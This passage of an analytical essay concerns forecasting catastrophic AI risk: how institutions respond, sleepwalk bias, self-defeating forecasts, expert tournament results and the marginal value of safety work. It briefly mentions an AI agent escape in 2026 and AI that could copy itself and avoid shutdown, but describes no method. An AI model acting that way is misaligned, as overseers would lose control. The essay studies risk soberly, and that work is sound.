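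The accord partly follows advice from Shah's 2025 interview. He wanted outside experts to study each company in detail, and agreed that central banks' supervision of commercial banks was almost exactly the right model. But a central bank can insist on seeing a bank's books, whereas under the accord each company hires its own auditor, who may lose the contract by being too critical.

Some measures have legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation of several AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, though the state can withhold these reports from the public. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027. But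 the European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 at the earliest.

Companies and officials noticed the danger and acted within weeks, before anyone had died, which is a fair reason for optimism. But another escape followed within ten weeks, and the government answered with promises nobody can enforce, which supports a more pessimistic view. Suppose, for illustration, that such a quick reaction is twice as likely if institutions are competent than if they are not, and that a repeated failure is half as likely. The two observations would then cancel out and leave a person's overall opinion of institutions unchanged, but they should still change the person's opinion about particular steps. P(action if seen) looks higher than many pessimists expected, at least when acting means a delay of a few weeks, while there is still little evidence about P(enough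 if action).

### How much of the response was a default response

Even the quick reaction doesn't cleanly show what institutions do by default, because people working specifically to reduce the risk from AI shaped much of it. METR and Redwood exist largely because their founders worried about dangerous AI. Redwood's research has influenced how Google DeepMind plans to monitor its models, according to Shah. OpenAI judged Astra's hacking abilities against danger levels in its Preparedness Framework, a policy that grew out of the same concerns. Campaigners helped pass the laws in California and New York.

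Shah's 90% estimate was for a scenario in which the safety field vanished in 2019, leaving only its existing research. Redwood, METR, the Preparedness Framework and both state laws came later. In that scenario, developers would have had to respond to the events of 2026 without them, so even a perfect response with them in place would not have confirmed his estimate.

Other parts of the response probably needed no such effort. Hugging Face had an ordinary commercial reason to investigate a break-in and warn its users. OpenAI had reason to fear lawsuits, angry customers and the Federal Trade Commission. Those pressures would probably have led it to tighten its security anyway, though it might have kept training meanwhile and let fewer outsiders examine the results.

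Without targeted effort, the danger itself would also have been different. Shah says Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind partly out of concern about safety, and the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had similar concerns. If nobody had taken powerful AI seriously so early, developers in 2026 might have had fewer safeguards but also less capable agents to contain.

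## Forecasts that change the response they predict

A prediction is self-defeating if people act on it in ways that make it less likely to come true. A forecast of disaster, for example, may prompt people to prevent the disaster, and the forecast will then look like a mistake. Early warnings about AI influenced what developers did in 2026, so nobody can judge those warnings just by whether a disaster followed. Anyone who estimates a catastrophic risk therefore has to decide how much of a response to assume, including the response to the estimate itself.

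### Sleepwalk bias

In 2016 the Swedish philosopher Stefan Schubert argued that forecasters often underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming. He called this sleepwalk bias, because such forecasters imagine people sleepwalking into the disaster. His examples included Karl Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do too little to stop a revolution, and fears about scarce resources and the year-2000 computer bug. Schubert thought catastrophes could have happened in most of these cases if people hadn't worked hard to prevent them.

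He suggested two causes. Forecasters often just extend a trend because that is easier than working out how people will react to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is what the speaker would bet on after allowing for everything people are likely to do, while a warning describes what will happen unless people act. "The city will flood" could be either, and a listener who mistakes a warning for a prediction will think the speaker more pessimistic than they are.

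Speakers have a reason to leave this unclear. Everybody knows that people will act on an obvious danger, so a warning about what would happen if they did nothing may not alarm anyone. A high overall probability of disaster is more alarming and may prompt more action. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* uses this to explain why climate scientists often sound gloomier in the popular media than in their papers. A forecast that allowed for future climate policies would be more accurate, but the scientists worry that it would weaken support for those policies.

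Schubert thought sleepwalk bias was one reason to be less pessimistic, but that other reasons might outweigh it. He also thought people who study existential risks might already have corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected. He added that optimistic predictions can defeat themselves too. If people believe a forecast that somebody else will deal with a danger, fewer of them will deal with it. He therefore thought it would be dangerous to do less about existential risks because of the bias.

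Critics objected that his cases were hand-picked, and they listed disasters that happened despite warnings, such as the Second World War and much of the damage from climate change. Some of the standard examples of averted disasters are also weaker than they look. Thomas Malthus's famous prediction that the world would run out of food was conditional on population growing without limit, and he described ways people might have fewer children. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war partly because the Soviet Union collapsed, which surprised almost everyone, so it is a poor example of people foreseeing a disaster and finding a way to avoid it.

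Schubert's claim is about forecasts, so a list of disasters doesn't refute it either. If forecasters expect institutions to fail to handle 60 of 100 dangers, and institutions fail to handle only 40, the forecasters were too pessimistic even though 40 disasters happened. To measure the bias, researchers would need a representative set of past forecasts that stated how people would respond, and few forecasts do. Schubert also guessed that people distinguish too little between dangers. If so, they will expect too little of institutions when the problem is easy and too much when it is hard.

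### A forecast that moves its own target

A small model shows how a forecast can defeat itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has a probability of 0.4 if nobody acts. A forecaster publishes a probability q, and people respond by cutting the risk by a fraction 2q, up to complete prevention. For any forecast up to 0.5, the actual risk is then:

r(q) = 0.4 × (1 − 2q)

| Published forecast | Cut in the risk | Actual risk |
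|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 20% | 0.32 |
| 0.22 | 44% | 0.22 |
| 0.40 | 80% | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0 |

A forecaster who ignores the response will announce 0.4, and the risk will fall to 0.08. One who trusts people to solve the problem completely will announce 0, and the risk will stay at 0.4. A forecast is accurate only if it equals the risk that remains after people have heard it:

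q = 0.4 × (1 − 2q), so q = 0.4 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.22

A commenter on the Unfolding Atlas essay pointed out that an accurate forecast always exists if the response changes smoothly with the forecast. At a forecast of 0 the actual risk cannot be lower than the forecast, and at a forecast of 1 it cannot be higher, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1. If the response is all-or-nothing, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose the risk is 0.4 unless governments act, and they prevent the catastrophe whenever the forecast is 0.3 or higher. Any forecast below 0.3 is then too low, because the risk stays at 0.4, and any forecast of 0.3 or higher is too high, because the risk falls to zero.

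Forecasters may not find the accurate number by trial and error. Suppose one starts at 0.4 and keeps publishing the latest risk, while people relax whenever the forecast falls. The forecasts will go from 0.4 to 0.08, 0.34 and 0.13, and slowly settle at 0.22. If people reacted more strongly and cut the risk by three times the forecast, the forecasts would alternate between 0.4 and 0 forever, because people would do enough to remove the risk after a forecast of 0.4 and then stop after a forecast of 0.

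Announcing the accurate forecast, 0.22, leaves almost three times as much risk as announcing 0.4, so a forecaster who wants to protect people would publish a different number from one who wants to be accurate.

Forecasters can avoid this conflict by stating the risk both with and without a response. In the example, the forecaster could say that the risk is 0.4 if nobody acts and 0.08 if people carry out a particular programme. These numbers stay correct whatever people do after hearing them, because each already specifies what people do. If the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that people will carry out the programme, the overall risk is:

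0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.18

Only the 70% can still change when people hear the forecast. A reader who disagrees with the 0.18 can also see whether they disagree about the danger, the programme or people's willingness to carry it out. Unfolding Atlas recommends conditional forecasts like these, and suggests that some disagreement about AI risk arises because people assume different responses without saying so.

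Conditional forecasts are harder to check, however, because only one of the conditions can come true. They also need a clear baseline.

### Crying wolf

In the model, a forecaster could remove the risk by announcing 0.5, but this would stop working once people noticed the exaggeration. Suppose they decide that forecasters double their numbers, so they halve every number they hear. An announcement of 0.4 then leaves a risk of 0.24 instead of 0.08. An honest newcomer who announces 0.22 leaves a risk of 0.31, because people halve that number too.

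Robin Hanson similarly feared that people would learn to ignore alarms about AI. He also saw less need for early alarm than many others did. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said he expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late, and saw no compelling reason to spend heavily on the problem before people understood it better.

But an alarm can be false without being exaggerated. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that if losing a flock is a hundred times worse than answering a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to prevent one loss. By that reasoning, shepherds who never raise a false alarm probably stay silent too often.

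Stating a probability makes it easier to tell an honest false alarm from an exaggeration. If a forecaster gives each of ten unrelated dangers a 5% chance, there is about a 60% chance that none of them happens, so people have no reason to stop listening if none does. If the forecaster had given each a 50% chance, the chance of none happening would have been only about 1 in 1,000, and people would be right to trust the next forecast less if none did.

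Old false alarms are especially poor evidence about a danger that grows. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander admits that repeated false alarms about an elderly president's mental decline had made him complacent. He put the chance of new dementia at about 4% a year, so someone who had checked two years earlier and found nothing wrong should have allowed about an 8% chance that the president had since developed it. Similarly, a false alarm about the AI systems of 2019 is weak evidence that those of 2026 are safe.

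*The Lemoine Effect*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the first alarm about AI always comes too early because the most easily alarmed person raises it. Others rightly dismiss it, then dismiss later alarms because everyone already "knows" the worry is silly. The name refers to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who drew ridicule for claiming that one of the company's AI models was sentient.

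This is close to Hanson's worry, but it leads to different advice. If somebody will always raise the alarm too early, careful forecasters cannot protect the public's trust by keeping quiet. It is also unclear how much false alarms damage trust, since the false alarm over Hurricane Bertha seems to have done little damage.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Published estimates of catastrophic risk usually include an assumption about the response, but it is seldom stated. The largest set of such estimates comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies how to improve forecasting, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The other 89 were experts, many of them on AI, nuclear war, pandemics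 or existential risk in general.

Participants forecast alone and in teams, exchanged written reasons and revised their numbers over four stages. FRI offered prizes for persuasive arguments. It couldn't wait until 2100 to find out who was right, so it also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction included any fall to below 5,000 people. The medians were:

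| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

For the AI questions, the experts are those who specialised in AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

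The experts were not a typical sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The way FRI asked its questions may also have affected the answers. In its separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% for one version of the question and about 1 in 15 million for another, which asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An FRI employee thought tournament participants were less easily swayed by such changes, but nobody had tested this.

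In the teams' written reasons about AI, people with low estimates of the risk often expected governments to regulate AI if it became dangerous, and expected humans to keep control of nuclear weapons and other critical systems. People with high estimates thought that companies would put profit first, that the public might dismiss such a strange threat, and that there might be few chances to correct a mistake. But the teams mainly disagreed about whether powerful enough AI would arrive by 2100 and whether it could kill almost everyone. The tournament had no question about how high the risk from AI would be without countermeasures, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap between the estimates comes from different views about countermeasures.

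### Concerned experts and sceptics

In April and May 2023, FRI investigated the causes of the gap through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

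The four main disagreements were about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. One sceptic compared society to an immune system that reacts when something harms it. A concerned participant replied that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that governments had handled nuclear weapons and climate change poorly.

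Some concerned participants had at first expected less of a response to the danger than they later did. Six lowered their estimates during the study, and three of those gave policy responses as a reason. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were paying more attention to the danger. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination and a slowdown now looked more likely, and another went from 25% to 20%. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, and admitted, "I did not really include this as part of my original model". This looks like sleepwalk bias, although the correction was small.

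A sceptic with the pseudonym James described what Rosenberg and colleagues call a warning paradox. His forecast was low partly because AI safety researchers made high ones, since worried people are more likely to act on the danger. He suspected that their forecasts might be high partly because people like him were so relaxed. He found it "perhaps unwise" that he was more confident in the researchers' progress than they were. If the researchers had trusted his forecast and stopped working, he would have lost this reason for optimism.

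Different expectations about society's response still cannot explain most of the gap between the groups. If the sceptics had agreed with everything behind the concerned group's 20% except how much society would do, they could have reached 0.12% only by believing that the additional response would prevent more than 99% of the remaining catastrophes.

The sceptics were not very confident in society over longer periods. They gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within 1,000 years, while the concerned group gave 40%. Some of this agreement is due to the list of outcomes being wider than before, as it included the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. But the interviewer in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) plausibly inferred that the sceptics mainly expected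 trouble to take longer, and were not sure that people would prevent it.

The response may still matter indirectly, because slower progress would give institutions more time. Karger, FRI's research director, also suggested that the two groups might differ in how much they trust regulation in general. In the tournament, people who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, which is consistent with people differing broadly in how fragile they think the world is.

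The participants' conditional forecasts provide more direct evidence. On one question about AI regulation, all 11 concerned participants would have lowered their estimates if the answer was yes. Six of the 11 sceptics would have done the same, and the other five would not have changed theirs. Some of those five may already have assumed that regulation would come, while others may have thought it unnecessary.

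Neither group expected the next few years to settle the argument. The best question they found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

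By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

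| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These results weaken one reason for the superforecasters' low estimates, that powerful AI might be a long way off, but other reasons remain. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without that assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The questions defined extinction slightly differently, and only some participants answered, but even with this assumption the superforecasters were much less worried than the experts.

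The results also do not show whose view of institutions is right, because the AI questions measured what the technology could do, not how anyone dealt with it. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate participants did not hold noticeably different views about long-term risk.

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about two remedies for climate change. Making hydrogen with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. This is the reverse of sleepwalk bias, because the forecasters expected more from the response than it delivered, but two technologies are weak evidence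 about human effort in general.

### Counting the ways to survive

Forecasters can also make their assumptions about the response visible by separately estimating the probability of each way of avoiding catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might avoid destruction by AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming powerful enough. If they don't, humanity might ban research on more powerful systems. If powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity. If its goals don't, people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems.

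Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that each later one fails given that the earlier ones failed. The table shows the results for several imaginary people. Each entry before the last column is the chance that a route succeeds if humanity needs it.

| Person | Barriers | Ban | Safe goals | Oversight | Destruction |
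|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 66% |
| Believer in a ban | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 48% |
| Believer in safe goals | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |

Destruction here includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and the figures cover a few thousand years. They are therefore not comparable with the tournament's forecasts for 2100.

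Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable, because each route has serious problems. A ban, for example, would need worldwide agreement and would have to last thousands of years, even though every developer would gain by breaking it. They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, for example at least 5%. To get below 5%, someone who gives the first two routes a combined 80% chance of success must give the last two a combined chance of more than 75%.

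People using the method must state their assumptions, but they still have to choose their own numbers, and small differences between those numbers grow when multiplied together. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this factor to the chance of survival, which differs only about threefold between the two.

The structure of the calculation matters as much as the numbers. The three-factor calculation for institutions multiplies chances of success, because people must see the danger, act and do enough. With a 50% chance at each step, institutions fail 87.5% of the time. *AI Survival Stories* multiplies chances of failure, because one success is enough, so four routes with a 50% chance each leave a 6.25% chance that all of them fail. People will therefore tend to sound more pessimistic when they list necessary steps than when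 they list separate escapes. The two calculations can be combined, since a ban is one escape but works only if people see the danger in time, agree on the ban and enforce it.

Listing the routes separately allows the risk to be calculated with and without a response. Scientific barriers need no response, but a ban and oversight depend entirely on what people do. Without a ban or oversight, the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk rises from 6.25% to 25%. If safe AI goals also require people to work on the problem, the risk without a response is 50%.

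Like the three factors, the routes are likely to succeed or fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that society is equally likely to be competent, with an 80% chance of success at each of the last three routes, or incompetent, with a 20% chance. The average chance for each route is still 50%. But with the same 50% chance of scientific barriers, the chance of destruction is:

0.5 × (0.2³ + 0.8³) ÷ 2 = 0.13

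This is about twice the moderate optimist's figure, because an incompetent society will probably fail at all three. So someone who learns that governments have failed to ban dangerous AI should also expect less from their oversight of it.

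## How the expected response changes the value of extra work

Marginal value is the good done by one more unit of work or money, given everything others will do, so estimating it requires some forecast of what they will do. One more researcher today may add little if governments and companies will spend billions on a danger before it arrives, but may make a large difference if they will do almost nothing, unless the problem is already hopeless.

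### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare global problems often split marginal value into three factors.

| Factor | Definition |
|---|---|
| Importance | Good done for each percent of the problem solved |
| Tractability | Percent of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | Percent increase in resources from each extra dollar |

Multiplying the factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. An extra $1 million doubles the resources of a field that has $1 million, but adds only 0.1% to a field that has $1 billion. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* compares global health, which receives about $300 billion a year, with factory farming, which receives under $100 million. By this measure, factory farming is over 1,000 times more neglected.

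Neglectedness often decides the ranking, because tractability seems to vary less. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts from a typical problem in which doubling the resources solves 10%. Doubling the resources for a problem ten times as tractable would solve it completely, and few problems that easy remain unsolved. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to solve 10% of it, and most problems worth considering are probably not that hard.

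A low budget can also be a sign that extra work would achieve little. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, lists three things people mean by neglectedness: that a problem receives few resources, that the speaker cares about it much more than society does, or that more resources would pay for more promising work. A problem can be neglected in the first sense because everyone who examined it found nothing useful to do. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* concludes that neglect is a weak guide to the value of extra work when other people are well informed, fairly rational and have similar values, because they would already have taken the best opportunities, as in the fields Yudkowsky calls adequate. Neglect is more informative for catastrophic risks, where even well-informed people have little selfish reason to pay for prevention.

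### Effort that has not happened yet

People usually measure neglectedness by present spending. Ord pointed out in *The Precipice*, for example, that the body responsible for the treaty against biological weapons had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. *about the neglectedness of longtermism and future work* accepts such figures but objects to how people compare one year's spending with a risk added up over a century or more.

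The essay gives the example of parents deciding whether to pay for the university education of their daughter Nadja or that of a distant descendant, whom they value equally. The descendant will have parents of her own, so a fair comparison has to count the help she will get later. If Nadja's parents count only present help, the descendant looks far more neglected, because Nadja already gets plenty of support and nobody is doing anything for the descendant yet.

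The same correction applies to a catastrophic risk. Let R be all the effort the problem will ever receive, including effort that people have not yet made, and suppose that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of R solves the same additional share of the problem. The share solved is then:

S(R) = a + k ln R

where a and k are constants. The gain from one more unit of effort is the slope of this curve:

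dS/dR = k/R

Marginal value is therefore proportional to 1/R, so a tenfold rise in R cuts it to a tenth. This holds even if the extra unit of effort comes decades before the rest, as long as early and late effort are interchangeable.

Suppose each tenfold rise in effort solves another 20% of a problem, people are spending $100 million on it this year, and a donor adds $10 million. The donor's estimate of the gift's effect depends heavily on which spending total they use.

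| What the donor counts | Total effort | Share of the problem the gift solves |
|---|---|---|
| This year's spending | $100 million | 0.83% |
| Twenty years at the present level | $2 billion | 0.043% |
| Twenty years with a large default response | $20 billion | 0.0043% |

A donor who looks only at this year's spending overestimates the value of a gift about 19-fold if effort stays flat, and about 190-fold if the optimists are right about the default response. This error would cancel out in comparisons between problems if they all attracted effort at the same rate, but it changes the ranking when one danger will alarm rich and powerful people as it approaches and another will not.

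An estimate can also allow for future effort directly. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated in 2019 that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise happen. As *about the neglectedness of longtermism and future work* notes, the 1% can't include catastrophes that others would have prevented later. So the $1 billion would have to prevent more than 1% of the catastrophes that would happen if nobody did anything.

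Present work may also change how much others do. If each dollar spent now attracts five more later, it adds six dollars to the total, so its effect is about six times as large. If the work instead reassures people and they spend less, its effect shrinks and could become negative.

### Where logarithmic returns come from

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed logarithmic returns as an approximate law for fields that contain many different problems. His theoretical argument requires that the problems vary widely in difficulty, that their difficulty has little to do with how much good it does to solve them, and that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others.

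Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, and that every solution does the same amount of good. Researchers who start with the cheapest will solve the first ten for $10 million, the next ten for another $100 million and the last ten for another $1 billion. Total spending must therefore rise about tenfold for each additional ten solutions.

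Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field where they work on all of them at once. With 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, the value of extra effort fell by a factor of 1.4 as total effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, compared with a factor of 2 under the logarithmic rule. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

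Some evidence for the law comes from outside such models. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would imply. American approvals of new drugs followed a similar pattern, though Cotton-Barratt warns that this may have other causes.

The rule can also describe a single problem of unknown difficulty, the subject of *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014). If the cost of a solution is equally likely to lie between $1 million and $10 million, $10 million and $100 million, or $100 million and $1 billion, each tenfold increase in spending adds a one-in-three chance of success. The logarithm here reflects uncertainty about the cost, so anyone who learns more about the true cost should stop using the rule.

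Cotton-Barratt applied the rule to research that others would eventually do anyway. In his example, resources for medical research grow by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by 0.6 months a year, so a 3% increase in total resources is worth about 0.6 months. If the 3% growth continues, the gain falls to about 0.45 months after ten years and 0.14 months after fifty, because later research would have produced much of it without the increase.

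Better medicine helps patients every year it is available, but preparation for a catastrophe may matter only when the danger arrives, and by then others may have done most of the same work. Early research on a catastrophic risk therefore loses more of its value to later effort than early medical research does, unless it gives later researchers something they could not have produced in time.

### When the rule fails

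In a new field, returns may fall more slowly than the rule predicts. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. Under a square-root rule, a tenfold rise in R reduces marginal value by a factor of only about 3.2. However, the study counted first-rate contributors, and their number may be a poor measure of progress.

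Some problems have nearly constant returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a garden, where each lorry removes about as much as the last. Other people's effort hardly reduces the value of one more lorry until the pile is gone.

In other cases, the first money spent achieves almost nothing. A commenter on the same essay pointed out that raising spending on a COVID-19 vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would not have brought an appreciable chance of success, because distribution alone would cost far more, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Feng likewise notes that infrastructure and legislation may need a large investment before they bring any benefit. When most of the value comes only once a task is finished, each percent of progress looks almost worthless except the last, which looks disproportionately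 good. *Against neglectedness* therefore recommends using the average value of a percent for such problems. People who expect a large default response to such a problem may have more reason to contribute, because the total is then more likely to reach the amount needed.

A field may also be unable to use money yet. For example, nobody funds teleportation research because nobody knows where to start. Another commenter studied ways of adapting to extreme heat and decided against recommending the area to donors because they could not find any organisations working on it.

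The most important exception for catastrophic risks is early work that later institutions will need. Suppose a frightened government is willing to spend any amount on checking AI systems for dangerous goals, but nobody has found a way to check. Its money cannot quickly replace years of research. If E is early work and L is later work, progress might then follow:

progress = √(E × L)

In this case, a tenfold increase in L makes an extra unit of E about 3.2 times as valuable, whereas under the logarithmic rule the same increase could reduce that unit's value to a tenth. For example, Congress's willingness to act after the Exxon Valdez spill made the years of work on earlier proposals more valuable. Someone who expects a large default response should therefore put less effort into work that institutions will do later and more into work they will need done by then.

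### How far pessimism raises the value of work

So far, a weaker default response has made extra work more valuable by lowering R. But it also lowers the chance of success, and when that chance is very low, most extra work is wasted.

A convenient way to show this uses odds. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A small increase in the log-odds changes the probability by about:

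change in p ≈ change in log-odds × p(1 − p)

If a piece of work raises the log-odds by 0.1, the gain in probability is as follows.

| Chance of success beforehand | Approximate gain |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 |

The work adds about 25 times as much if the chance of disaster is 50% as it does if the chance is 1%. It adds as little when disaster is almost certain as when safety is almost certain.

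Yudkowsky used this measure in an essay dated 1 April 2022, when he thought humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI. He proposed judging each person's contribution by how much it raised the log-odds of survival, so that people could see progress even when the probability stayed close to zero. Doubling the odds counts as one "bit", whether it raises the chance from 1 in a million to 2 in a million or from one third to one half. He also said he had worked hardest when he thought the chance was around 50%, where extra work changes the probability most.

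The curve assumes that the same work multiplies the odds by the same amount, whatever the starting odds. This would be reasonable if success depended on many small advantages that add up, along with some luck. It would be wrong if the situation were desperate because one essential thing was missing. Work on anything else would then achieve nothing, while work that supplied the missing thing might achieve far more than the curve implies.

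The value of the work also depends on why somebody gives success a probability of 50%. If they think the outcome is delicately balanced, the work adds 0.025 to that probability. If they think the problem is either so easy that success is 99% likely or so hard that it is 1% likely, but have no idea which, the work adds only about 0.001, because it would hardly change the result in either case.

Log-odds are also a poor substitute for probability as the final goal. A plan that is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival gives an average chance of 0.55%. That is better than a guaranteed 0.5%, but the plan's average log-odds are lower. Yudkowsky defended log-odds as a short-term guide, when people expect further opportunities to build on each gain.

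The two effects of pessimism fit into one formula. If the log-odds of success rise by c for each unit of ln R, the value of one more unit of effort is:

dp/dR = c × p(1 − p) ÷ R

The next table applies this to three imaginary people who agree about c, with the optimist's value set to 1.

| Person | Chance of success | Total effort expected | Value of extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.9 | $20 billion | 1 |
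| Moderate pessimist | 0.5 | $2 billion | 28 |
| Extreme pessimist | 0.01 | $500 million | 4.4 |

The moderate pessimist has by far the most reason to work on the problem. The optimist has the least, mainly because they expect so much effort from others. If they were just as optimistic because the problem looked easy, and expected only $2 billion of effort, extra work would be worth ten times as much to them. Two people who both think things will probably be fine can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to help.

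### Christiano's estimate

Paul Christiano thought that AI would probably turn out well and still worked on AI safety. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, which could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. This estimate covers only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and get one with other aims, not misuse or other dangers. He said he had made the number up and it would be higher if AI came soon.

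His optimism rested on several ways to avoid disaster, which he called saving throws. There might be no serious problem, people might cope by trial and error, researchers might solve it on paper beforehand, or developers might decline to build something that would destroy what they value. Even an AI with the wrong aims might not be so bad. He put the chance of a serious problem at about two in three, and the chance of solving it on paper at one in three or more. Together, these figures give at most about a 44% chance that humanity needs one of the other saving throws. For the total loss to be 10%, those would have to fail in about 23% of such cases.

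Christiano guessed that a good understanding of the problem, and enough people working on it, might reduce the loss from 10% to 5%. He thought that one more person could easily achieve a thousandth of that improvement:

0.05 ÷ 1,000 = 1/20,000

Each person would preserve one part in 20,000 of the future's expected value. If that meant lowering by 1 in 20,000 the chance that everyone now alive dies, it would save about 400,000 lives on average. Even if Christiano overestimated the effect a hundredfold, it would still save 4,000. A person can therefore think that AI will probably be fine by default and still give it priority, because a small reduction in the chance of a very large loss can be worth more than a certain success elsewhere.

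The weakest part is the claim that a thousand people could halve the loss, for which Christiano offered little evidence beyond how few people were working on the problem. The thousand would also not contribute equally. Suppose the field starts with 50 people, grows to 1,050 and has logarithmic returns. The first newcomer would then preserve about one part in 3,000 of the future's value, and the last about one part in 64,000. So if many other people will join anyway, one part in 64,000 is the better estimate of what one more person adds.

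In a later interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan (2021), Christiano estimated the loss at 10% or 20%. These guesses are too rough to show whether the risk had grown.

### How many risks can be this large?

Christiano had a general reason to doubt high estimates. He argued that few things can make the future 10% worse, because if many could, hardly any value would be left. In the 2019 interview he imagined 100 such risks. If they are independent and each destroys 10% of what remains, the future keeps 0.9¹⁰⁰ of its value, or about 1 part in 38,000.

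The argument is much weaker when there are fewer risks. The table shows how much value remains with different numbers of independent 10% risks, and how much people would gain by reducing one or all of them to 5%.

| Number of risks | Value left | Gain from halving one | Gain from halving all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 5 | 59% | 3.3 points | 18 points |
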